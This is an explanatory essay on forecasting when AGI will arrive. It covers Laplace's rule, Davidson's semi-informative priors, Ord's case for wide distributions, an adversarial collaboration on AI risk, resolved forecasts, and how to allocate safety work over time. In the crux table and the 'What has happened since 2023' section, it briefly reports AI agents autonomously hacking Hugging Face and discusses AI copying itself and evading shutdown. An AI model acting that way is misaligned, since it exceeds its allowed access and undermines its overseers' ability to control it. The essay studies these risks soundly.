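With steady exponential growth, equal chances for each doubling give equal chances for each calendar year, up to the year in which effort reaches $M$. At 10.7-fold annual growth, that year is about three years away in the first column, six in the second and 12 in the third. A trillionfold is roughly the gap between today's effective compute and the highest of Cotra's biological anchors. Someone who uses that anchor as the upper limit and expects growth to continue at this pace should give even odds of success by about 2032. That date depends on the chosen limit, because it is the halfway point to reaching it. If growth slows, as constraints on chips and money suggest it will, the later years get a much larger share of the probability.

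Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem might instead use a Pareto distribution, an older idea that needs no upper limit. The chance of success during each doubling is then $1 - 2^{-\alpha}$, however many doublings have already failed. If $\alpha$ is 0.15, that chance is about 10%. The forecaster has to choose $\alpha$ instead of $M$, and Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find $M$ easier to judge.

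Both distributions assume that the problem has a solution. Cotton-Barratt agreed that he should have mentioned this assumption after a reader asked how long he would expect to practise a Harry Potter levitation spell before it worked. A forecaster can account for impossibility separately. If there is a 20% chance that the task is impossible, the 10% chance of success in the next doubling falls to 8%. If that doubling doesn't bring success, the chance that the task is impossible rises to 22%.

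### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, $p$, and starts by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Applied to something that has failed $n$ times and never succeeded, the rule gives the chance that it will also fail the next $m$ times as

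$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Tom Davidson applied this to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which most people regard as the start of AI research, as one failed trial. That gave 64 failures by 2020 and a 20% chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. The same calculation at the end of 2026, with 70 failures and ten years left, gives 12%.

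Davidson rejected the 20% because the rule implies that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. After a long run of failures the choice of unit hardly matters, and both months and years give 20% by 2036. But the rule's initial probabilities are far too high, which keeps its later estimates too high for a long time.

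The rule is also behind the common argument that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. For AI, that would mean a 50% chance of waiting at least another 71 years. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. Nobody would expect it to come down in another month, because people know that buildings usually last much longer.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

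Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced its starting assumption with a little background knowledge. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much time, labour and computing had gone into AI, and whether AGI existed yet. This person would also know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds. If it is $1/N$, and the forecaster updates on failures at Davidson's preferred rate, the chance of success in the next $m$ trials after $n$ failures is

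$$\frac{m}{N + n + m - 1}$$

With $N = 2$, this is Laplace's rule. With $N = 300$, Davidson's central value, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Lowering $N$ to 100 raises the chance to 9%, and raising $N$ to 1,000 lowers it to 1.5%.

To choose $N$, Davidson looked at several kinds of comparable achievement. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build took a median of 75 years. Because he had picked successes, he thought a cautious reader should assume a much lower rate for such projects in general. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, though he doubted that AGI is much like a conjecture. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that he put the yearly chance of one below 1 in 130. He called these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

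Davidson's formula gives little support to the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. If the yearly chance of success was 1/300 at the start, 64 years of failure reduce it only to 1/364. Anyone who gives AGI a very low chance of arriving soon must have thought it extremely hard from the start or have other evidence.

Calendar years don't measure how much work people do, so Davidson also tried two other definitions of a trial. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the most computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. Both resemble Cotton-Barratt's prior because equal percentage increases in effort count equally.

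| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The second and third rows are higher because AI has been growing unusually fast. Davidson estimated that AI research grew by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for US research as a whole, so it got through more trials each year than a typical field. He then combined the three definitions, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and reached an overall estimate of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 when trials are calendar years.

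Davidson also calculated that the overall estimate would become 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Another of his assumptions is out of date. His central case assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $1 billion and use chips 100 times as cost-effective as those of 2020, which comes to about 22,000 times the computing used for GPT-3. Physical computing has instead grown roughly 3.6-fold a year, which would reach that level in 2028. This faster growth means that more trials remain before 2036, but also that more have already failed, so a new estimate would change less than one might expect.

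### What the answer depends on

Changing only the definition of a trial moves Davidson's central estimate from 4% to 15%. The log-uniform prior has the same problem. A forecaster might say that AGI needs at most 1,000 times the effort so far. If effort means research, which grows 11% a year, that limit is 66 years away. If it means effective compute, the limit is three years away. A forecaster who accepts the 1,000-fold limit for both measures has contradictory beliefs about the date.

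The start date also matters, mostly when the first-trial probability is high. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% if trials began in 1956 and 19% if they began in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. With 1/300, the chances are 4.2% and 4.8%. If trials began in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, the chance falls to about 0.2% with either first-trial probability. But this calculation gives a year of the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the 1/300 estimate rose to about 3%.

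A first-trial probability of 1/300 means that in 1956 there were even odds of success within 299 years. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong objected that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability, and that the whole method is therefore useless. This goes too far, because the number can be interpreted as above. But the reader was right that the method needs such a number, which is a guess about the distance, measured in years of work instead of hours or operations.

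Erdil's odds from 2023 nearly matched a curve in which the chance of waiting longer than $t$ years is $40/(40+t)$. Davidson's formula has the same shape, with $N + n - 1$ in place of 40. At the end of 2026, $N + n - 1$ is 71 under Laplace's rule and 369 under Davidson's central prior for calendar years. The chance of success within ten years is 20% on Erdil's curve, 12% under Laplace's rule and 2.6% under Davidson's prior. So Erdil, the most pessimistic of the three forecasters in 2023, was still more optimistic than someone who had been isolated since 1956, presumably because he had seen GPT-4.

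The most serious limitation of these priors is that they ignore what AI systems can do. Davidson left this out deliberately, so his formula would give the same answer if AI in 2026 could not write a sentence. He meant the result as a starting point, to which forecasters would add other evidence. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 50% takes evidence that is about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. AI that completes a week's software work may well be evidence that strong, but a forecaster can't tell without judging how likely such AI is to appear decades before AGI. That judgment depends on the remaining distance, which forecasters already disagree about.

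Specific evidence can also justify a lower probability of very early success. Cotton-Barratt points out that another $100 spent today will not produce fusion power today, whatever a smooth curve implies, because anyone can see that the solution isn't that close. Davidson thinks people should simply extrapolate when they can measure what fraction of a project is complete, as they could with the Human Genome Project.

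His formula also handles upper limits poorly. Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI needs more than $10^{20}$ operations and is 90% sure it needs no more than $10^{40}$. Because the formula always keeps a long tail, it can meet that condition only by assigning more than a 50% chance of success by $10^{23}$. A log-uniform prior reaches 50% at about $10^{31}$. Davidson therefore switched to a log-uniform prior when he treated the computation done by evolution as a likely upper limit, and his estimate for 2036 rose to 22%.

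### Difficulty in separate lumps

A smooth prior also treats the work as a single quantity, but AGI may require several separate advances. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem can contain nearly all the difficulty, so solving the other parts makes little progress on the whole. Some parts, such as building chip factories, may also require a predictable minimum amount of work, which would rule out the lowest values of $D$.

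Davidson tested this by splitting AGI into independent parts, each with its own prior. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held fixed, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with 100. Splitting the task makes success in the first few decades less likely, which leaves more of the probability for later decades. The calculation also doesn't specify how many parts remain, so there may be only one left.

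The answer changes completely if a forecaster claims to know that several parts remain. The next table applies Laplace's rule to each of them.

| Independent parts still unsolved in 2020 | All solved by 2036 | All solved by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14% |

Someone who is sure that AI still lacks three unrelated abilities can therefore dismiss AGI by 2036 even with Laplace's very optimistic rule. But independence is a strong assumption. As Davidson notes, it implies that if researchers had solved 997 of 1,000 parts, their success would not make the last three seem easier. In practice, one method has often helped with many abilities at once, as neural networks did. The table fairly represents the belief that AI needs several more breakthroughs, but it is not evidence for any particular number of them.

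### Ord's case for wide distributions

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for wide distributions without using any of these formulas. He forecasts transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

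Ord first argues that too many well-informed people disagree for a forecaster to be confident of a narrow range. A confident forecaster has to think that equally capable people with other views are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although among equals that should happen about half the time. Those people also come from different fields, and nobody can judge all of their evidence.

Ord also points out that the forecasters are much less certain than their reputations suggest. When he wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance of such AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Ord says a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it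 would happen, and Ord thinks this is a better summary than "four years".

Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions are surprisingly similar in width when compared as ratios. Kokotajlo's interval runs from about one year to 25 years, a 25-fold range, and Ord's covers a 33-fold range. They differ mainly in their centres. Cotton-Barratt's test requires roughly this width, though in effort rather than time.

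The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks, because forecasters are only equals if they have seen the same evidence. Several of the forecasts that Ord presents date from 2022 and 2023. Erdil now expects full automation much sooner than he did then, so averaging in his old view would widen the distribution for no good reason. An equal mixture of Kokotajlo's and Erdil's November estimates gives at least a 35% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. That is still far from certainty in either direction, so newer forecasts reduce the disagreement but don't remove it.

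Some of the forecast's width also comes from the difficulty of defining the target. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Broad Timelines* complained that people could argue for years about whether AI is able to take over. Ord replied that precise targets also lead to disputes. When forecasters are asked when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, they end up arguing about the last 1%, which may include jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons.

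### Does recent evidence justify a narrower range?

Someone else who replied to Ord gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. This commenter agreed that distributions should be wide, but thought the arguments for an early date were good enough that other experts' views should change the forecast only slightly. Allowing for those views moved the commenter's median a little later and also raised the chance of a very early date.

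The case for a narrower range has become stronger since Ord's essay, which came out eight months before METR's report on Anthropic. After that report, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away, and said that AI self-improvement might not work.

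But the forecasters who know this evidence best disagree about how much it narrows the range. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an automated coder was far narrower than Halstead's or Lifland's, although all three used the same model. Three months later, the group inferred an acceleration that surprised them. The acceleration favours earlier dates, but their surprise is a reason to distrust narrow intervals. Another reader of Ord's essay noted that for artificial superintelligence, a more distant target, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

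Recent evidence does more to raise the chance of an early date than to rule out a late one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that current methods will reach AGI within five years and a 30% chance that something unknown is missing, in which case the wait is log-uniform between five and 100 years. There is then a 10% chance of waiting more than 37 years. If new evidence cuts the 30% to 15%, the 37 years falls to 14, and if the evidence cuts it to 10%, to five. The median stays below five years throughout, so two people with nearly the same median can have very different ranges because one of them is a little less sure that nothing essential is missing.

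## What evidence would bring the two sides together?

Most new results about AI do little to settle how far away AGI is, because both sides expected them. When METR's time horizon doubles again, people who think AGI is near aren't surprised, and neither are most people who think it is far off. A result can bring the two sides together only if it was more likely on one view than on the other.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If $S$ is a short distance, $L$ a long one and $E$ the new evidence, then

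$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(L \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid L)}$$

Suppose an optimist gives 80% to a short remaining distance and a pessimist gives 20%, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The trend in time horizons then continues for another six months. If that was 90% likely with a short distance and 80% likely with a long one, the likelihood ratio is 90/80, or only 1.125. Multiplying each person's odds by this ratio moves them to 82% and 22%.

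| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| The trend continues | 1.125 | 82% | 22% | 60 |
| A result 4 times likelier if the distance is short | 4 | 94% | 50% | 44 |
| A result 36 times likelier if the distance is short | 36 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| A result 4 times likelier if the distance is long | 0.25 | 50% | 6% | 44 |

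Twelve continuations of the trend would have about the same effect as one result in the third row, but only if they were independent. In practice, they all depend on the same training methods and growth in computing, so the twelfth adds much less evidence than the first.

The optimist's odds stay 16 times the pessimist's in every row. The two come close to agreeing only when the evidence is strong enough to make both nearly certain.

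All this assumes that the two sides agree on what the evidence means, and often they don't. Suppose the optimist thinks a test result is four times more likely if the remaining distance is short, while the pessimist thinks the test is irrelevant. The result then raises the optimist's probability of a short distance from 80% to 94% and leaves the pessimist's at 20%. The gap grows from 60 points to 74, although neither has misapplied the rule.

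### Eight weeks of trying to agree

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, concludes that the disputes are mainly about causes and predictions, not moral values. Evidence ought to help with such disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute tried earlier to find out which evidence would help through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what would change their minds.

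*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project, run in April and May 2023, on the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about the risk, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, had recommended most of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, most of them with a moderator.

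Their views hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, not to anything they had heard in the project. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's best arguments well.

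The two groups disagreed partly because they had different views of the remaining distance. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected slow progress in physical abilities and a long tail of important tasks that AI couldn't do. The gap between the dates therefore came largely from different views of what would remain after AI had mastered most cognitive work.

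### The cruxes they found

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which people could check by 2030. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four questions. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how their view of the risk would change if it happened. The table gives group medians for five events. Before participants considered any of these events, the two groups' median risk estimates were 25% and 0.10%.

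| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The computing needed for the best results on a leading test falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
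| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |

The METR question reduced disagreement the most, but not by much. In the pair the researchers used as typical, a sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. A positive finding would widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If 2030 ended without such a finding, the gap would shrink to about 19. Both thought this outcome more likely, so the expected gap was 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than before. Halving their disagreement would take about 13 questions this good, even if the questions were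 entirely independent.

Several popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. The question about safety researchers would probably drive the groups further apart, because the concerned group would take the researchers' opinions very seriously while most sceptics would ignore them. For each group, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind among people it already trusted.

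The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find a single question that would settle the matter, because if one existed they would already disagree less. That is plausible but not always true. In the paper's own hypothetical example, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, and both think it depends almost entirely on whether AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030. They expect different things by then, so waiting would settle their argument. The real participants mostly disagreed about later events.

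People are also not very good at predicting what will change their minds. After spending ten minutes on a question about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% for the risk if this happened. After an hour, their median was 17%, below where they had started. Some had expected new AI policies to have little effect on their views, but then changed their views because of policymakers' interest in AI.

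### What has happened since 2023

The mathematical event seems to have happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important problems. Both groups had thought such an event unlikely, though oddly the sceptics had given it the higher probability. According to their own 2023 forecasts, the event should leave the groups about 20 points apart.

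The event in which a power-seeking system is disabled may also have happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's technical report describes how the company then moved to contain them. The study's definition of power-seeking includes autonomous hacking, but people could dispute whether containing some agents counts as disabling the system. If it does, the forecasts in the table imply that the concerned group would become more worried and the sceptics' views would barely change.

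The METR question is open until the end of 2030. The hack alone doesn't answer it, because an evaluator would have to conclude that AI had all three abilities. Nothing suggests a 100-fold efficiency gain within a month. Crox used a threefold annual improvement in his assessment of Cotra's forecast, and at that rate the gain would take about four years.

### Forecasts that have come due

Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. More can now be checked, and Todd has compared about 18 months of them with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

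| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
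| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median of about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

An earlier tournament had a similar outcome. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that later occurred.

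Todd includes his own forecasting errors. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium problems by the end of 2027. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so AI can reach high scores on a test sooner than its early low scores suggest.

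Forecasters were wrong about some things, but most correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Todd's own median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high.

The company leaders' good record doesn't apply directly to AGI. Todd's rule would stretch their forecasts of one to four years to a range of one to 12 years, but the rule comes from forecasts of the next step, where the distance was short and fairly clear.

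In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* differently, by comparing events with the scenario's timetable. It estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, but notes that it underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

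Other parts of the scenario fared worse. China has not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and the forecasters' largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. Coding uplift had also fallen well behind schedule, partly because the forecasters have since lowered their estimate of its starting level. They had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so the overall percentage is rough.

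### Faster progress over the same distance

These scores are mostly evidence about the speed of progress. A forecaster who thinks AGI is 36 doublings away and learns that each doubling takes four months instead of seven should cut her expected wait from 21 years to 12. But the faster pace gives her no reason to think that AGI is 12 doublings away instead of 36.

People who underestimated test scores should usually move their forecasts much earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for example, gave a median date of 2050. If they had expected half the true speed of progress but were right about the distance, their corrected date would be around 2038, still much later than Kokotajlo's.

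The same problem affects the grading of *AI 2027*, which had to assume how much progress an automated coder requires. A scenario with the same first 18 months but an automated coder in 2045 would get the same grade so far. Narayanan and Kapoor had no strong near-term disagreements with the *AI 2027* authors, so events up to now are only weak evidence against them too.

Some results are evidence about the remaining distance. Todd gave the mathematical breakthrough a low probability partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics, that gap turned out to be small. This weakens the case for expecting a long wait on the grounds that AI seemed incapable of original ideas. But proofs are unusually easy to check, so the result is much weaker evidence about whether AI can choose a business strategy.

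We might also give more weight to people who correctly forecast the speed of progress, since they may understand AI better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should make us trust its forecasts for 2100. Judging speed and judging distance are different skills, so a good record of forecasting test scores should make us trust someone's AGI forecasts somewhat more, but not fully.

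Paul Christiano, one of the five safety researchers named in the 2023 study, said in 2026 that strong quantitative signs of a long wait are gone. Losing evidence for one view matters even without new evidence for the other. If a pessimist lowered her probability of a short distance from 50% to 20% because of signs that were four times as likely with a long one, she should return to 50% once she no longer believes in those signs. A pessimist whose view never depended on such measurements doesn't have to change her forecast. Some weaker signs of a long wait also remain, such as the slow growth in reliability on OpenAI's own research tasks.

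### Tests that could separate the two views

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners would have to revise assumptions behind long timelines if they saw AI either complete software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Automating that much research would count strongly against the view that research needs people throughout. Completing the software projects is a weaker test, because many people who think AGI is far away already expect AI to master software.

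Better tests would measure the abilities the two sides disagree about. The predictions below follow from each side's arguments, though neither side has formally committed to them.

| Test | If the distance is short | If the distance is long |
|---|---|---|
| AI managers run real businesses against human managers for years | AI catches up with people within a few years, without training for that particular business | AI keeps losing, even as its software scores rise |
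| Developers train a model only on checkable tasks, then test it on uncheckable ones | Much of the gain carries over | Little of the gain carries over |
| An AI and a new employee spend three months in the same unfamiliar job | The AI improves about as quickly as the person | The AI soon stops improving and repeats its mistakes |
| AI does all the research in a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips | Progress becomes many times faster | Progress at most doubles, then slows as ideas get harder to find |

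Andon Labs' café and shop have no similar human-run businesses to be compared with. A proper trial could set up 20 pairs of similar businesses with the same starting money and rent, and have an AI run one of each pair and a person run the other. If AI managers were as good as people, they would win about ten pairs. They would be nearly 90 times as likely to win six or more pairs if they were as good as people as they would be if they had only a one-in-ten chance of winning each pair.

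That would be a good test of present ability, but both sides expect AI to lose now, so a single trial would change few minds about the remaining distance. Researchers would have to repeat it with new models each year, include the cost of running the AI, and keep people from quietly correcting its decisions.

For the second test, researchers need a common scale. Wiblin points out that it is unclear what it would even mean for a model to get 20% better at clean tasks but only 10% better at messy ones. One option is to measure both in doublings of the time horizon, with human judges grading the messy work without knowing who did it. If $d$ is the doubling time on clean tasks and $s$ is the share of each doubling that carries over to messy work, then a target that is $n$ doublings away on messy work takes

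$$T = \frac{n\,d}{s}$$

With ten doublings left and a doubling time of four months, the wait is a little over three years if all the progress carries over, almost seven years if half does and 33 years if a tenth does. Two people could therefore agree on every published software score and still make forecasts three decades apart because they disagree about $s$, the share that carries over. Developers could shorten the longer waits by training directly on messy work, but the experiment would measure only how much progress carries over without that training.

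AI companies are best placed to run this test and the one with a fixed supply of chips, because both require the companies' own models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders could run the other two, although business trials lasting a few years would be expensive.

The two sides should write down their probabilities, and a deadline, before any test begins. Suppose they agree that AI managers have a 70% chance of matching human ones by the end of 2028 if the distance is short, and a 10% chance if it is long. Suppose also that the optimist gives an 80% probability that the distance is short, and the pessimist 20%. Success would raise those probabilities to 97% and 64%, and failure would lower them to 57% and 8%. They would still disagree, but success would move the pessimist above 50%, and failure would leave the optimist only slightly above it.

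## What should be done when the date could be near or far?

Tests that could bring the two sides together would take years, and governments, companies and researchers have to act before the results are in. To compare plans, they need the probability of each possible date and the value of each plan if AI arrives then. The expected value of a plan is

$$V = \sum_t p(t)\,v(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that advanced AI arrives in year $t$ and $v(t)$ is what the plan is worth in that case.

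The median date alone is not enough to tell whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose an emergency security plan costs 1 unit and prevents 10 units of harm, but only if advanced AI arrives within two years. Two forecasters share a median of 2035, but one gives a 5% chance of arrival within two years and the other gives 25%. At 5%, the plan prevents 0.5 units of harm on average, half its cost, but at 25% it prevents 2.5 units and is well worth buying.

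The median can even fall in a period the forecaster considers unlikely. She might give a 45% chance to the next three years because current methods may be enough, and another 45% to dates more than 20 years away because something essential may be missing. That leaves 10% for the years between. Her median falls in those years, so a plan designed around it would suit only the least likely case.

### Forecasts without a decision

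Forecasters have worked much more on $p(t)$ than on $v(t)$. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) complains that people seldom tie AI forecasts to a particular decision. Someone thinking of founding a startup can look up how often startups succeed, estimate the chance of each step, and compare the likely returns with a salary. By contrast, an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus opened with questions whose answers seem unlikely to change anyone's decisions, such as how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 and how much computing the best graphics chip would provide per dollar.

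Sempere suggests asking whether a given line of safety research will succeed, or whether funders will renew their grants to a safety organisation, though he concedes that these may be worse forecasting questions. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how the date would change under different policies, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether she can do anything about it. Such forecasts are hard to check. If people reduce a risk because forecasters rated it high, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise.

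### Why early dates deserve extra work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that people trying to make AI safe should put more work into preparing for early dates than their probability alone suggests. If AI arrives early, researchers will have had less time to work on safety, and extra work usually achieves more when less has been done. Also, only people working now can prepare for an early date, while a late date leaves time for others to contribute.

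He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the work done, which is also what his log-uniform prior implies. If $W$ is the total work by the time AI arrives, one more unit raises the chance of success by $k/W$, where $k$ is a constant. When that arrival date has probability $p$, the unit is worth

$$\frac{p\,k}{W}$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early date, by which researchers will have done 10 units of work, and an 80% chance of a late date, by which they will have done 100. With $k$ set to 1, a unit of work aimed at the early date is worth 0.2/10, or 0.02, and a unit aimed at the late date is worth 0.8/100, or 0.008. Work aimed at the early date is therefore two and a half times as valuable, even though the late date is four times as likely.

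Only some of the new work should go to the early date, because each unit added there makes the next one less valuable. After 15 more units, the early date has 25, and another unit is worth the same for either date. From then on, the best split is one unit for the early date to every four for the late one, which matches their probabilities. Someone with 30 units should therefore put 18 toward the early date and 12 toward the late one. If other people have already added the first 15 units, early work no longer has an advantage.

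Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, with "soon" meaning within 20 years and "later" meaning the 50 years after that. In their median answers, AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, work on the soon case was 1.5 times as relevant because people could better foresee what would help, and the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later case. But the answers varied so much that using the lowest answer to every question gives about one-eighth, and using the highest gives about 150.

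His "soon" period ends in 2035, and many forecasters now think AI is at least as likely to arrive by then as later. That strengthens the case for early work, but the growth of safety research since 2015 weakens it.

The same reasoning applies to claims that one more push would make AI safe. finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, warns against treating a best guess about the required work as if it were certain. Suppose that others will do 10 units, and someone who thinks the problem needs 12 adds another 3. If she is right, her work makes all the difference. But on a log-uniform prior from 1 to 1,000 units, her work raises the chance of success by only

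$$\frac{\ln(13/10)}{\ln 1000} \approx 4\%$$

Cotton-Barratt replied under finm's post that a single guess can also make work look more hopeless than it is. Someone sure that the problem needs 100 units of work would think 3 more units were pointless, but under the same wide distribution, those 3 units still add four percentage points to the chance of solving it.

### What would reverse the example

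Some projects, such as training students or building a new research field, take years to produce results. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried a version in which work leads to more work, so that 1% more today means 1% more at every later date. The value of a unit then depends on how much work people have done so far, rather than how much they will have done when AI arrives. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later case had already received three times as much work as the soon case. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the soon case. He thought the right answer lay between the two versions.

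In the example, a unit invested in growth has to become only 2.5 units by the late date to match a unit spent on the early date. Over 15 years, that takes growth of a little over 6% a year. Only growth that wouldn't have happened otherwise counts, so training the students adds much less if they would have joined the field anyway.

People can also spend money too early. In a companion post on research funding, Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it for a year first. If $B$ is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, $z$ is total spending so far and $i$ is the interest rate, research now is better as long as

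$$\frac{kB}{z} > i$$

With his illustrative values of 1/15 for $k$ and 3% for $i$, waiting becomes better only when total spending exceeds about twice $B$. But this assumes that a dollar buys equally useful research in either year, and safety researchers may learn much more from next year's AI systems than from today's.

Work aimed at the earliest arrival dates may achieve little. If AI arrives in six months, a new research programme will probably contribute nothing, however few people are working on the problem. The formula misses this because it gives the highest value to work where almost none exists. A better target is the earliest arrival date that leaves enough time for the work to help.

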